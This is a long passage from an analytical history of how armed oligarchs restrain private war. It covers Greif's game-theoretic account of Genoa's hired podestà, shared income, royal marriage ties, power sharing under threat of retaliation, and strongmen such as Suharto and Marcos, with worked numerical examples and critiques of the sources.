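In 1154 the emperor Frederick I Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to bring the cities of northern Italy back under his control. The next year he destroyed Tortona, and the Genoese began fortifying their city. According to Filangieri (2023), in *Il Comune*, citizens worked without pay on the city walls begun in 1157, and the archbishop pledged his own movable goods to help raise money for them.

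The clans served together in the consulate again from 1154, and until 1162 they held nearly equal numbers of posts. Genoa also gained or renewed privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean.

Greif argues that the threat from the emperor helped the clans cooperate over trade as well as defence. A clan that seized Genoa would have had to defend it alone against the emperor, so the city was less worth seizing. Each clan could therefore let the other grow richer without hiring as many extra supporters as it would otherwise have needed.

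Greif reports that the value of Genoa's long-distance trade reached fourteen times its 1155 level within nine years. The figure comes from the only surviving notary's register from the period, so part of the rise may reflect one notary's growing business. The spread of the privileges is better evidence, because treaties and the city's annals record them.

In 1162 Frederick confirmed the consuls' authority along the coast from Monaco to Portovenere, and Genoa promised him a fleet to conquer Sicily in 1164. The fleet was ready that year, but Frederick did not come. Civil war had resumed in Germany, and a league of cities had formed against him in northern Italy. The Genoese clans began fighting each other the same year and did not stop until 1169. The Manecianos won and controlled the consulate from 1171 to 1189, when the fighting started again. One annalist wrote that it was rare to see a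 citizen walking in the city without armour.

The clans could not simply return to the arrangements of 1150. They now had far more privileges to fight over, and a clan that proposed giving them up would have driven the ordinary Genoese, who lived by trade, to support its rival. Sharing the income differently was no easier, because a clan that received more could also hire more supporters, which would make its promise not to attack less credible.

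Greif concludes from this that a common enemy brings lasting peace only under two conditions. First, no clan can make a separate deal with the enemy. Genoa met this condition in the 1150s, but Iceland did not, because its chieftains competed for the Norwegian king's support. Second, the period of danger must weaken the clans. Genoa's clans instead spent it recruiting clients and fortifying their quarters, so they were better prepared for war in 1164 than in 1154.

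### The podestà's contract

Frederick's son, the emperor Henry VI, demanded ships for his own attack on Sicily in 1194. Genoa stood to gain privileges there, which would go to Pisa if it refused. The Carmadinos would not take part this time and threatened to set up a rival commune. Henry's agent proposed that the consuls accept a podestà, an official from outside who would govern the city for the emperor. The consuls agreed, and both clans joined the campaign. The podestà died during the campaign, and the Genoese chose his successor without asking Henry. Henry refused to recognise the new podestà and threatened to treat the city as a rebel, but the Genoese went on appointing their own.

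The podestà was the city's military leader, judge and administrator. He had to come from outside Genoa. A council of members representing districts rather than clans chose him, under the outgoing podestà's supervision. After his term, usually one year, he and his soldiers had to leave and agree not to return for several years.

The podestà brought his own soldiers and judges, a force that the Genoese historian Vito Vitale described as neither negligible nor considerable. The city paid him generously, but he had to stay for fifteen days after his term while auditors examined his conduct, and pay any fines before he left. Many Italian cities also withheld the last instalment of the salary until the audit was over. Fornasiero (2022), in *Il sindacato del podestà nel Trecento*, studies the audit of Giuliano Spinola, a podestà of Reggio Emilia who bore the name of one of the Maneciano families.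 Evidently, a man from a clan that feuded at home could serve as a neutral governor in another city.

The strictest rules barred the podestà and his relatives to the third degree from socialising with the Genoese and from buying property, marrying or doing business in the city. Each clan dominated its own part of Genoa, so he moved from quarter to quarter until the city built him a residence.

From 1196 eight nobles, one from each district, shared in the administration and kept watch on the hired judge. Very few of them came from the families that had fought the civil wars. A council had to approve the rules of his office, and the full assembly of citizens decided major questions. Genoa wrote down its laws in 1229, which made it harder for the clans to win clients by doing them favours in court.

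The podestà and the city that hired him also had reputations to protect. Genoa recruited from a handful of cities, and the contract was read aloud in the assembly of the podestà's home city. If he let a war break out, he might not be hired again, and a city that cheated him might be unable to recruit a successor.

### Strong enough to tip a fight, too weak to win one

A podestà with a small force could not beat a clan on his own. In Greif's model, he fights an attacker only if the clan under attack also fights, so that clan has good reason to resist. The would-be attacker expects to face both and does not attack.

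An attacking clan could try to bribe the podestà instead, but once it had won, it would have no reason to pay him more than he could take from it by force. A weak podestà could take very little, so he could not trust a promise of a large bribe. The ban on marriages and joint business ruled out rewards that did not depend on his strength, such as a rich wife from the winning clan.

The numbers below are invented, not Greif's. Each clan has 100 fighters, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the fighters. A peaceful future is worth 80 to a clan, sole control of the city is worth 200, and each participant loses 10 by fighting. The podestà receives his wage of 60 only if an attack fails. Ruling Genoa himself would be worth 120 to him, less than it is worth to a clan, because he is an outsider. A bribe cannot exceed what he could expect to gain by turning on the winning clan.

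| Podestà's fighters | Attacker's chance against the other clan and the podestà | Attacker's expected gain | Podestà's gain from resisting | Largest believable bribe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90 | – | – | War |
| 5 | 49% | 88 | 21 | 0 | War |
| 30 | 43% | 77 | 24 | 18 | Peace |
| 100 | 33% | 57 | 30 | 50 | He joins the attacker |

With 5 fighters the podestà stays honest but doesn't deter an attack, because the attacker still expects more than the 80 that peace offers. With 100 he would be an excellent guard if loyal, but he does better by selling out. The arrangement works when he has between 23 and 41 fighters. Raising his wage from 60 to 80 raises the upper limit to 73, which is a reason to pay him well.

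The clans must also be roughly equal. If one grows to 150 fighters while the other stays at 100, a podestà with 30 can no longer deter it. His wage depended on neither clan controlling the city when his term ended, so he had a reason to protect the weaker clan without destroying the stronger one.

### Trade and the return of civil war

By Greif's estimate, Genoa's long-distance trade grew by 3 per cent a year between 1160 and 1191 and by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214. In 1314 it was worth more than 46 times as much as in 1160. These figures imply growth of only about 1.6 per cent a year after 1214, so trade grew fastest between 1191 and 1214. The estimates rest on a small number of notaries' registers, however, and Greif says elsewhere in the chapter that trade does not seem to have expanded between 1164 and 1189. Population growth also suggests a boom. Genoa doubled in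 size between 1050 and 1200, and by 1300 Venice was the only larger city in northern Italy.

Greif dates the end of the system to 1339, about 150 years after it began. That is generous, because the longest period in which podestàs governed without alternating with consuls or having a captain over them was only about forty years, from 1217 to 1257. Consuls and podestàs alternated until 1216, according to Filangieri's *Famiglie e gruppi dirigenti a Genova (secoli XII-metà XIII)* (2010). In 1257 a revolt made Guglielmo Boccanegra captain of the people, with more power than the podestà, and he held the post until his fall in 1262. In 1270 Oberto Spinola and Oberto Doria, from two of the greatest noble families, took over as joint captains, and they were in charge when Genoa destroyed Pisa's fleet at Meloria in 1284. The podestà's office did survive these changes, and Greif, who acknowledges the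 rise of the *popolo*, the non-nobles, holds that it kept the same basic structure throughout.

The podestà held the clans apart but never had a reason to dissolve them. He was useful only while there were armed rivals to balance, and each clan still had to be ready to fight if another grew weak or strong. They went on fortifying their houses, recruiting clients and teaching their sons that an injury to the family required revenge. Vendetta killings took place even in churches, and some clans asked the pope for permission to build churches of their own. Families also joined in *alberghi*, artificial clans whose members adopted a common surname by contract. By the fifteenth century, about thirty of these dominated the city.

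Prosperity made this arrangement less stable. In the invented example, if peace, control of the city and the podestà's wage all become worth twice as much while a fight still costs 10, the workable range shrinks from 23–41 fighters to 36–41, so 30 fighters no longer deter an attack. If the city becomes four times as rich, no number works. Greif argues more generally that the gains from rebellion kept growing, but there was a limit to how severely anyone could punish a rebel.

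Trade had also enriched families outside the old clans, who formed their own armed factions. In 1311 Genoa submitted to the German king, hoping a strong outsider would restore order. In 1339 it turned to a doge, a ruler from within the city. Neither solved the problem, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

### What historians dispute

The date of 1194 is doubtful. Orlandi (2023), in *Le magistrature e le loro curie*, dates the decision to appoint a foreign podestà to 1190 and the first holder, Manegoldo di Tetocio of Brescia, to 1191. If so, the Genoese had tried the office before Henry VI's agent proposed it, and the fighting continued for three more years. This weakens Greif's account of how the clans came to accept a podestà, but is less of a problem for the model, in which a podestà brings peace only if his strength, his pay and the balance between the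 clans are right.

The number of clans is a bigger difficulty. Filangieri counts about fifty families in the governing group in the 1130s and 1140s, half of them very recent arrivals, and nearly ninety between 1160 and 1190. These families could afford to fight on horseback or equip galleys, so he and Greif agree that this was not a government of peaceful merchants. But by Greif's own figures the Manecianos held 18 per cent of the consulships before 1122 and the Carmadinos 13 per cent afterwards, far below the Visconti's 65 per cent in Pisa. The leading clan may also have changed because the consuls' terms became annual in 1122, which opened the office to many more families.

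Greif replies that the smaller clans belonged to the patronage networks of the two large ones, or allied with them, and that he leaves them out for simplicity. This is a fair defence if the ninety families formed two blocs. Many may have done so during the civil wars, but there is less evidence that they did in the quiet years before 1154, and Filangieri's thesis treats the viscounts' families as "an open problem".

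Historians also disagree about what the podestà was for. Vitale saw him mainly as a professional administrator whose appointment ended the competition for consulships, and thought that the gains from cooperation kept the peace. Jacques Heers thought the podestà imposed peace by force. Greif asks why, if Vitale is right, the same gains had not kept the peace under the consuls, and why, if Heers is right, a man strong enough to subdue the clans did not make himself ruler. These are good objections, but Vitale may still be right about the motive. In the entry for 1190, the year in which Orlandi places the decision to hire a podestà, the annalist blames the city's troubles on the envy of the many men who wanted to be consul. Filangieri connects the decision with a governing group that was becoming harder to enter. The Genoese could have hired a podestà to stop a scramble for office and then found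 that he also deterred the clans from fighting.

Other critics object to the method. Elster's *Rational Choice History* (2000), a review of *Analytic Narratives*, the collection in which Greif published an earlier version of his study, called the project "a case of excessive ambition". A critic quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions* says that such work only matches the details of an institution to some model of rational choice. Greif's *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth* (1997) had defended combining narrative and theory on the ground that neither alone can answer some questions about Genoa. The criticism is strongest against his account of the podestà's contract, because a ban on local marriages would fit almost any theory of an impartial governor. It is weaker against his account of the years before 1194, because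 the consul lists and annals could have contradicted the model's prediction that the clans would cooperate over trade when Barbarossa arrived and fight when he was no longer a danger.

Many Italian cities hired podestàs in the same decades, including cities without two evenly matched clans, so the balance between the Manecianos and the Carmadinos cannot be the general reason for the office. Greif argues that the same title covered different arrangements. Pisa's first podestà, from 1190, was a local count who served the emperor, and by 1199 the Visconti controlled the office. Pisa appointed outsiders only after a war between the Visconti and the count's family in 1237. In Verona, Ezzelino da Romano served as podestà in the 1220s and went on to rule the city for more than twenty years. His family had its own castles in the region and far more fighting men there than a podestà could bring to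 Genoa on a one-year contract.

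## Shared income, marriage ties and the power to retaliate

Genoa's clans had a common enemy for about a decade and a hired judge for much longer. Many armed rivals have had neither of these, nor a council with rotating offices like Venice's. They may still avoid war if it would ruin an income they share, if their families have intermarried, or if the loser could retaliate. Scholars have studied these restraints in different places, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

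### Income that a war would destroy

In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the economists Douglass North and John Joseph Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast describe how societies without a strong state keep their most dangerous members from fighting. In what they call a limited access order, or natural state, armed leaders and their allies recognise one another's control over land, trade, courts or churches, and shut everybody else out. Their incomes then depend on the agreement, so a leader who attacks another risks his own income.

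In the simplest example, there are two armed leaders, and neither dares to disarm first. They can still divide the land and accept each other's half, and the truce lasts as long as each expects more from his half in peace than from a war for the whole. Over time each leader gathers traders, priests and administrators, who make his half more productive and would also lose from a war.

Part of the income comes from keeping competitors out. Suppose two lords each license a single salt merchant. The merchants can charge high prices, and the lords take a share of the profit. If the lords go to war, each has reason to let smugglers undersell the other's merchant, and the profit disappears even if the fighting destroys no property.

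The rest of the income depends on farmers planting and harvesting and carriers bringing goods to market, and both tend to stop when they expect soldiers. A leader who lives on rents and tolls therefore loses income soon after fighting starts, and loses much more than one who lives on something a few men can extract under guard. In Sierra Leone in the 1990s, for example, armed groups fought over river diamonds, which diggers with shovels and sieves went on extracting during the war.

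Genoa's clans had income from both joint raids and trading privileges. In Greif's model, the privileges were something to fight over, and only the raids gave the clans a reason to keep the peace, because a war between them would have ended the raids.

North and his co-authors add that each leader's share must roughly match his strength. In an invented example, lords A and B share an income of 100. A war would permanently destroy part of it, and the winner would take the rest. Each lord therefore refuses any share smaller than what he could expect from fighting, which is his chance of winning times the surviving income.

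| Income a war destroys | A's chance of winning | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Does an equal split hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| 40 | 80% | 48 | 12 | Yes |
| 40 | 90% | 54 | 6 | No |
| 10 | 50% | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| 10 | 60% | 54 | 36 | No |

The more a war would destroy, the more the lords' shares of the income can differ from their relative strength before anyone attacks. If a war would destroy little, a small change in strength is enough to cause an attack.

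If the lords agree about who is stronger, some other split would always suit both better than war, so B could give A more. He may refuse because, as in Genoa, A could spend the extra income on fighters and then attack to take the rest. If the lords disagree about who is stronger, there may be no split that both accept. Suppose they are dividing 100 and a war would destroy 10. A puts his chances of winning at 80 per cent, while B puts A's chances at 50 per cent. A then demands at least 72 and B at least 45, which add up to more than 100. If a war would destroy 40, they demand only 48 and 30, so a deal is possible.

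Lebanon is a modern case in which shares of power stopped matching each group's strength. Under an unwritten agreement of 1943, its leaders divided the highest offices among the religious communities. Christians had six seats in parliament for every five that Muslims held, a ratio based on the 1932 census. By the 1970s Muslims were almost certainly the majority, but no government had dared to hold another census, and several leading families had militias. The civil war lasted from 1975 to 1990, and the agreement that helped to end it gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. The mismatch was only one cause of the war, since Palestinian armed groups, Syria and Israel all took part.

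Allies who win a war can face a similar problem once their common enemy is gone. In *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Phillips and Wolford find that in 12 of the 26 winning coalitions they count since 1815, at least two members later fought each other. They analyse such break-ups with a model in which the partners' relative power changes, but the count alone does not show that these changes caused the fighting.

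*Violence and Social Orders* sets out a framework and illustrates it with history, such as the development of English land law, but does not test it. Its main statistics compare economic growth across countries since 1950. Rich countries without oil grew in more than four fifths of those years and the poorest countries in little more than half, although the poor ones grew at least as fast in their good years. The book attributes this to limited access orders coping badly with shocks. But a country that depends on one crop also suffers whenever the price falls, whatever its politics. The statistics do not measure whether any leader held back from war because of what he would lose. And since almost every lasting truce makes somebody richer, a historian looking back can nearly always find an income that seems to explain the truce.

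Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) came closer to a test by comparing districts of Colombia. Violence rose in coffee districts when coffee prices fell, and in oil districts when oil prices rose. Coffee needs many more workers than oil, so we would expect this if income from labour restrains fighting and oil income attracts it. However, they attribute the violence in coffee districts to poorer workers being easier to recruit, which is little evidence about whether the commanders had less to protect.

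### Kings who were related by marriage

European monarchs married their children to one another partly to end or prevent wars. The Dutch humanist Erasmus was sceptical, writing in 1516 that the bond broke as soon as one of the couple died, and that inherited claims gave relatives more to fight about. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2018) based their measure of the marriages' effects on his point about death.

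The data combine genealogies of Europe's Christian monarchies with lists of wars from 1495 to 1918. Each observation is a pair of countries in one year. Excluding years in which one person ruled both countries leaves 88,434 observations, and the pair was at war in 4 per cent of them. These monarchs are a reasonable stand-in for armed oligarchs because they had no superior and many could order a war themselves, although parliaments and ministers increasingly limited them in the nineteenth century.

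Benzell and Cooke measure kinship by counting steps through living people. A parent and child, two siblings, or a married couple are one step apart. If one king's son marries another king's daughter, the kings are three steps apart (father to son, son to wife, and wife to her father). Closeness is one divided by the number of steps, so it is a third for these two kings. It is zero for rulers with no chain of living relatives between them.

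In a simple comparison, Benzell and Cooke find no consistent link between how closely rulers were related and whether they went to war. But rulers had most reason to arrange marriages with the neighbours they were most likely to fight, so related pairs may already have been unusually prone to war. Benzell and Cooke therefore needed changes in kinship that nobody had planned. If only one marriage connects two kings and the wife dies in childbirth, the kings become less closely connected for a reason unrelated to their politics. If they then become more likely to fight, the loss of the tie is probably the cause.

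Benzell and Cooke found 274 people who died while on the shortest chain between at least one pair of rulers. Each death affected about 16 pairs on average. They identified the cause of death in roughly three quarters of cases and excluded twelve deaths that might have been political, including four executions and a duke killed by a cannonball. Most of the others with a known cause died of illness, old age or childbirth. They then estimated how much a death in the previous five years reduced closeness, and how much that reduction changed the chance of war. They compared each pair with itself at other times and controlled for the amount of war in Europe each year.

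A typical death reduced closeness about as much as lengthening a chain from four steps to five. It raised the chance of war in a given year by 1.65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, or about two fifths of the average rate of 4 per cent. Wars became more likely both to start and to continue. The increase lasted about eight years, roughly as long as the families took to rebuild their connections. For two kings linked only by their children's marriage, losing that link would raise the chance of war by 9.2 points. The American Economic Association's *Family ties* (2021) reports that the figure in the final version of the study is 9.5.

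A royal death might also cause a war in other ways, such as by distracting a king or leaving a throne empty. Benzell and Cooke looked at deaths of rulers' close relatives in general, whether or not they were on a chain, and found no similar rise in war. When they counted only people on the chains who were not rulers themselves, the effect of kinship remained but fell by almost half, so empty thrones may account for part of the main result. War was also slightly more common just *before* the deaths on the chains. Benzell and Cooke suggest that some people were too ill to act as go-betweens in their last year or two, or that historians date wars from earlier skirmishes. Both explanations are plausible but unproven. The 133 outbreaks of war in the five years after a death on the chains trace back to only 44 people, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

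Benzell and Cooke cannot use deaths to determine whether a new marriage between unrelated houses would have brought peace, because deaths can only break ties. They tried to test this with firstborn royal children of opposite sexes, but too few of them married each other. They also cannot say why relatives fought less. A princess at a foreign court could pass on messages, but she could also be a spy or a hostage.

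Erasmus's worry about inheritance has some support too. Pairs of rulers who shared a grandparent were at war about 2.3 percentage points more often than unrelated pairs, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. In 1660 Louis XIV of France married Maria Theresa, the Spanish king's daughter, to seal a peace. Seven years later, with his wife still alive, he invaded the Spanish Netherlands to claim them in her name. In 1700 their grandson inherited Spain, and most of western Europe was soon at war over it.

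Benzell and Cooke go further and credit closer kinship with 48 per cent of the fall in European war. Pairs were at war in 2.99 per cent of observations from 1495 to 1600 and in 1.36 per cent from 1800 to 1918. They estimate that the later figure would have been 0.78 percentage points higher if nineteenth-century rulers had been only as closely related as sixteenth-century ones. This estimate is much less secure than their main result. It skips the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when war must have been more common than in either period for the overall average to reach 4 per cent, even though kinship ties were spreading again after a low point in the 1580s. The First World War also broke out when chains of living relatives joined more than 95 per cent of the monarchies.

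Relatives could also make a war bigger. In 1619 Frederick V of the Palatinate, a Protestant prince in western Germany, accepted the crown of Bohemia against the Habsburgs' wishes. His relatives by blood or marriage ruled England, Denmark and Brandenburg and had led the Dutch, and all these states eventually joined the Thirty Years' War. *Kinship and Conflict*, a study of 145 African ethnic groups, finds that conflicts are more frequent, longer and larger in societies where people must help distant kin in a dispute. This is compatible with Benzell and Cooke's result, because a marriage can join two rival houses, while a duty to one's lineage brings more men to the same side. Marriage also did not connect all rivals. *Dynastic Networks* argues that Europe's princely houses were not one big family, and Catholic and Protestant dynasties rarely intermarried after the Reformation.

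Inside a single city, marriage could also help one family dominate the others. Benzell and Cooke cite John Padgett and Christopher Ansell, who traced Cosimo de' Medici's rise in Florence to marriages and business ties that placed his family between the other great families.

### Rivals who could retake the capital

Rivals can also keep a bargain because each could undo the other's victory. Roessler and Ohls (2018), in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, ask when rulers, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, bring rival groups into the government. Excluding a rival risks civil war, while including him risks a coup, because he gains ministries, access to the palace and perhaps soldiers. Roessler and Ohls argue that rulers share power only when both sides could credibly recapture the capital after losing it. A strong rival is dangerous to exclude, but he has less reason to attempt a coup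 if the ruler could retake the capital.

These invented numbers illustrate the argument. Control of the government is worth 100, and a ruler who shares it keeps 60 and gives his rival 40. A coup from inside the government succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but an ousted ruler with a strong group behind him retakes the capital half the time. An excluded rival always rebels, and wins half the time if he is strong and a fifth of the time if he is weak.

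| Ruler's group | Rival's group | Rival's expected gain from a coup | Value to ruler of sharing | Value to ruler of excluding | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 30 | 60 | 50 | Shares |
| Strong | Weak | 30 | 60 | 80 | Excludes |
| Weak | Strong | 60 | 40 | 50 | Excludes |
| Weak | Weak | 60 | 40 | 80 | Excludes |

When the ruler's group is weak, the rival gains more from a coup than from his share of 40, so a ruler who lets the rival in expects to keep the government only 40 per cent of the time.

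Paine objects in *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019) that the strength that helps a group rebel also helps it carry out a coup. If a coup in the first row had a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 60, the rival would expect 45 from it and would attempt it. Paine thinks a ruler may then exclude even a very dangerous rival, as in Angola after independence in 1975, which led to a long civil war. By contrast, he notes that some rulers included small groups that colonial governments had favoured in the army, because those groups could answer a purge with a coup.

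Paine reports that Roessler and Ohls count a group as strong if it is large and lives near the capital. This measure has an advantage over counting soldiers or weapons, because a ruler can change those by including or excluding the group but seldom decides where people live. But groups near a capital are often richer and better educated, or had closer ties to the colonial government, and a ruler might include them for those reasons.

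Broader figures also suggest that rulers face this choice. Coups have ended 35 per cent of the authoritarian regimes that have fallen since 1945, more than any other cause. Using Roessler's African data, Paine calculates that groups in the government were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. Regimes that shut out ethnic groups making up a quarter or more of the population had armed conflict in 30 per cent of years, compared with 15 per cent for other regimes. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, which covers 137 states between 1946 and 2013, links power sharing to a lower risk of rebellion but not to an end to coups.

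These comparisons have the same problem as the simple comparison of related kings, because governments choose their partners partly by how dangerous they are. Sharing power looks less effective than it is if governments include the most dangerous groups, and more effective if they avoid them. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models the government's choice to correct for this, but its results then depend on the model being right.

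*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) distinguishes sharing power from sharing money. A minister with a large salary and an official car can lose both by decree. He has a share of power only if the ruler would suffer for taking them away. In a country with weak courts and parliaments, that threat has to come from force, such as troops who obey the minister. Those troops protect the bargain but also threaten it, because he can use them to overthrow the ruler.

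The Roman oligarchs could and did retake their capital from one another, but they never settled on a division of power. After Sulla marched on Rome, Marius and his ally Cinna retook the city in 87 BCE while Sulla was away in the East, and Sulla won it back in 82. The winners killed many of the losers, partly because a rival left alive might come back. Roessler and Ohls's argument requires a loser who can still fight after the winner has done all he can to destroy him. A large population living around the capital meets that condition much better than a general and his allies.

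### Weart's peace among oligarchic republics

In *Never at War* (1998), the historian and physicist Spencer Weart argues that oligarchic republics almost never fought each other, which seems to offer armed oligarchs another reason for peace. The book is best known for arguing that well-established democracies have never fought each other.

Weart counts a state as an oligarchy if an elite, usually less than a third of the men, decides policy by voting and has tolerated dissent within its own ranks for at least three years. He counts a conflict as a war if it killed at least 200 people in organised battle. He examines ancient Greece, the Swiss cantons, fourteenth-century Flanders, the Hanseatic League of northern trading cities and Renaissance Italy. In his account, cities that became oligarchies abruptly stopped fighting other oligarchies, and started again if their regime changed. He accepts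 one clear exception, a battle between Bern and Lucerne in 1656, which he attributes to religion. The war that Chile and Peru began in 1879 may be another. He argues that oligarchs saw foreign oligarchs as people like themselves, and settled disputes with them by negotiation and arbitration as they did at home.

Critics have concentrated on the cases Weart leaves out. He excludes the wars between Rome and Carthage because, he says, no reliable source establishes what kind of government Carthage had. The political scientist Stephen Walt replied in *Foreign Affairs* that many modern classicists regard both states as oligarchic republics, and that the exclusion looked arbitrary and happened to protect the thesis. The ancient historian Eric Robinson listed other possible wars between Greek oligarchies, including those between Sparta and Argos, though Weart calls Argos a democracy. Weart answers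 that he never claimed there were no exceptions. This is fair, but a few more exceptions on the scale of the Punic Wars would largely undermine his claim that oligarchies "almost never" fight each other.

Weart also gives no estimate of how many wars to expect by chance. If ten states out of a hundred are oligarchies, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of states consists of two oligarchies, so a hundred wars between random pairs would include only about one between oligarchies. The objection has less force in places like Greece and Switzerland, where many oligarchies were neighbors, but settling it would require counting peaceful pairs as well as warring ones. Blank, Dincecco and Zhukov (2017) found in a systematic count for Europe between 1200 and 1800 that early parliamentary regimes fought significantly more wars than absolutist ones. These parliamentary regimes are not the same as Weart's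 oligarchies, and a state can fight often without fighting others of its own kind. Still, the result gives no reason to think that government by a council made states peaceful in general.

The larger difficulty is that Weart's claim concerns relations between states, not between oligarchs within one. He includes a state only if its elite already settles disputes by voting, so the states he compares already have the internal peace that armed oligarchs have to achieve. He classes medieval Italian cities whose great families fought from fortified houses as examples of "anocracy", in which no central authority can restrain private violence. Genoa fits that description for much of its history, so its four wars with Venice need not count against his claim, and its quiet years cannot support it.

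### Comparing the evidence

Benzell and Cooke have the best causal evidence, because nobody chose when the relatives linking two kings would die. Roessler and Ohls use a measure of strength that rulers mostly cannot alter, but they cannot rule out that groups near the capital differ from distant ones in other ways. North and his co-authors rely mainly on examples, and Weart's examples depend heavily on his definitions.

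This order does not rank the restraints by importance. A typical royal death raised the yearly chance of war by less than two percentage points, but a man deciding whether to attack might care far more about losing most of his income or facing an enemy who could retake the capital. Nobody has measured all these restraints in the same place. Related kings usually also had trade to protect and armies to fear, and both remained after a death broke the family tie.

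## Giving up arms: protection by a strongman or by a state

Shared income, marriages and the fear of retaliation gave armed oligarchs reasons not to attack each other, but left them their armies. Private wars end more completely when oligarchs have no armies, as under the strongman of a sultanistic oligarchy or the impersonal state of a civil one. In both cases, oligarchs gain protection from each other by accepting a power they cannot fight.

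### Why the promise is hard to believe

Suppose an oligarch with a fortune of 100 has to spend 30 of it on guards and walls. A stronger power offers to protect him for 10. The oligarch would save 20 and the protector would earn 10. But while the oligarch has guards, the protector would have to fight a battle to rob him. Once he sends them home, the protector could take the remaining 90, far more than the fee, with almost no effort. The protector may mean to keep his word when he gives it, but both can see that he will later have good reason to break it. If the oligarch therefore keeps his guards, both lose a bargain that would have left them better off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It also makes civil wars hard to settle, because rebels have to lay down their weapons before they learn whether the government will keep its promises.

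A protector with many clients has more to lose by robbing some of them. If 100 oligarchs each have a fortune of 100 and pay him 1 a year, he earns 100 a year. Seizing ten of the fortunes would gain him 1,000, but the other ninety oligarchs would move their money abroad and he would lose that income. Over another twenty years in power he would lose 2,000, so he leaves the fortunes alone, but if he expects only five more years he would lose just 500, so he seizes them. His promise not to rob his clients therefore becomes less believable as he ages or his hold on power weakens.

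The ruler's losses also depend heavily on how the other ninety interpret the robbery. If they think the ten victims had plotted against him, they may go on paying, and he loses almost nothing. In the model of four lords, the bystander helped the victim because he knew he was next. Under a strongman, nobody can easily know whether he is next, because no written rule distinguishes punishment from theft.

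### Suharto

Winters says in *Sultanistic Oligarchies*, the fourth chapter of his 2011 book, that oligarchs under a strongman have property claims but no absolute property rights. The strongman, himself an oligarch, enforces the others' claims across the whole system, but his personal rule makes this enforcement unpredictable. His position depends on how well he manages wealth defence for oligarchs in general. Winters adds that this usually involves preying on some of them individually, presumably because the others behave better after seeing him ruin someone.

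Suharto, an army general, took power in Indonesia between 1965 and 1967. Winters compares him to a mafia godfather who could break any oligarch, however rich. He settled disputes over property and contracts and limited how far the oligarchs could prey on one another. His predecessor Sukarno and General Nasution had already subverted a fairly independent legal system, and Suharto kept it from recovering so that the oligarchs had no alternative to him. They competed to get close to him, and those with more at stake needed to be closer.

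Indonesia's oligarchs under Suharto never traded arms for protection, because they had no arms. Suharto controlled the army before most of them were rich, and he could take back the fortunes he gave them. Many of the richest were ethnic Chinese, whom Indonesian politics largely shut out of high office. This probably made it safer for Suharto to enrich them, because a tycoon like Liem Sioe Liong had little chance of replacing him as president.

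Suharto's children upset the system once they grew up. Winters calls them the most predatory force within the oligarchy, and says that a circle of their associates joined in. In the early 1990s, his son Tommy gained control of a monopoly in cloves. Indonesia's clove-cigarette makers, including some of its richest families, had to buy from it at the price it set. Victims could not turn to Suharto, because even powerful generals got into trouble with him for complaining about the children. Shortly before the Asian financial crisis of 1997, he began grooming some of his children to succeed him. In principle, heirs give an ageing ruler a reason to keep his promises, since they will inherit the income that good behaviour brings, but in Indonesia the likely heirs were the people the oligarchs needed protection from.

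Suharto resigned in May 1998, as the economy collapsed and students protested. In Winters's account, the oligarchs stepped aside when he needed them, rather than bringing him down. *Oligarchy and Democracy in Post-Suharto Indonesia*, a review of the literature, contrasts this view with the more common one that a movement for democracy defeated him. The crisis makes the oligarchs' part hard to judge. At its lowest, the rupiah had lost more than four fifths of its value, so an oligarch who moved his money to Singapore may have been deserting Suharto or just protecting it from the falling currency.

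Afterwards the oligarchs protected themselves with money instead of militias. They used their media companies and party posts, and spent heavily on elections down to village level. Ethnic Chinese oligarchs financed indigenous candidates. Winters says the courts work routinely for most Indonesians but not in cases involving oligarchs, who can buy police, prosecutors and judges. An oligarch can therefore win a property dispute, but a richer rival could reverse the result.

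Some oligarchs came out of Suharto's fall much better than others. In May 1998 rioters burned Liem's house in Jakarta, and the state took over his bank, BCA, though his family kept a large food business. The Hartono brothers, whose cigarette company had been forced to buy from the clove monopoly, later gained control of BCA. By 2010 their $11 billion fortune was the largest in Indonesia.

### Marcos and Augustus

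Ferdinand Marcos had a harder task in the Philippines, where landowning families had kept private armies for generations. In 1972 he declared martial law, ordered the private armies to disband and had soldiers collect several hundred thousand guns. One of his main targets was Eugenio Lopez, whose family owned the Manila electricity company and a television network. Lopez had helped Marcos win the presidency and then quarrelled with him. The government closed the network and arrested Lopez's son. Lopez handed over the electricity company for a token payment in the hope of freeing his son, who stayed in prison until he escaped in 1977. Marcos gave his friends control of the sugar and coconut trades.

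Five years after Marcos fell in 1986, scholars still had not reached "even minimal consensus" on how to describe his rule, according to *Oligarchs and Cronies in the Philippine State*. He disarmed oligarchs and seized property, as a sultanistic ruler does, but he fits the type less well as a protector of oligarchs in general, since he ruined some of the greatest families to enrich his own circle. After his fall, the Lopez family recovered much of its business, and private armies returned in some provinces. In 2009 gunmen working for the Ampatuan family, which governed the province of Maguindanao, murdered 58 people, most of them in a convoy on its way to register a rival candidate. Indonesia's oligarchs had no old militias to revive, which may be why their competition after 1998 was more peaceful.

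Augustus turned a ruling oligarchy into a sultanistic one, as Meilaender notes in reviewing Winters's account of Rome. The senators had shared command of the legions under rules that kept armies out of the city. After Augustus won the last of the civil wars in 30 BCE, he kept 28 of about sixty legions and gave the discharged soldiers land or money. He chose the commanders in most of the provinces where legions were stationed. In 6 CE he set up a treasury to pay retiring soldiers, so they no longer depended on their generals for a farm.

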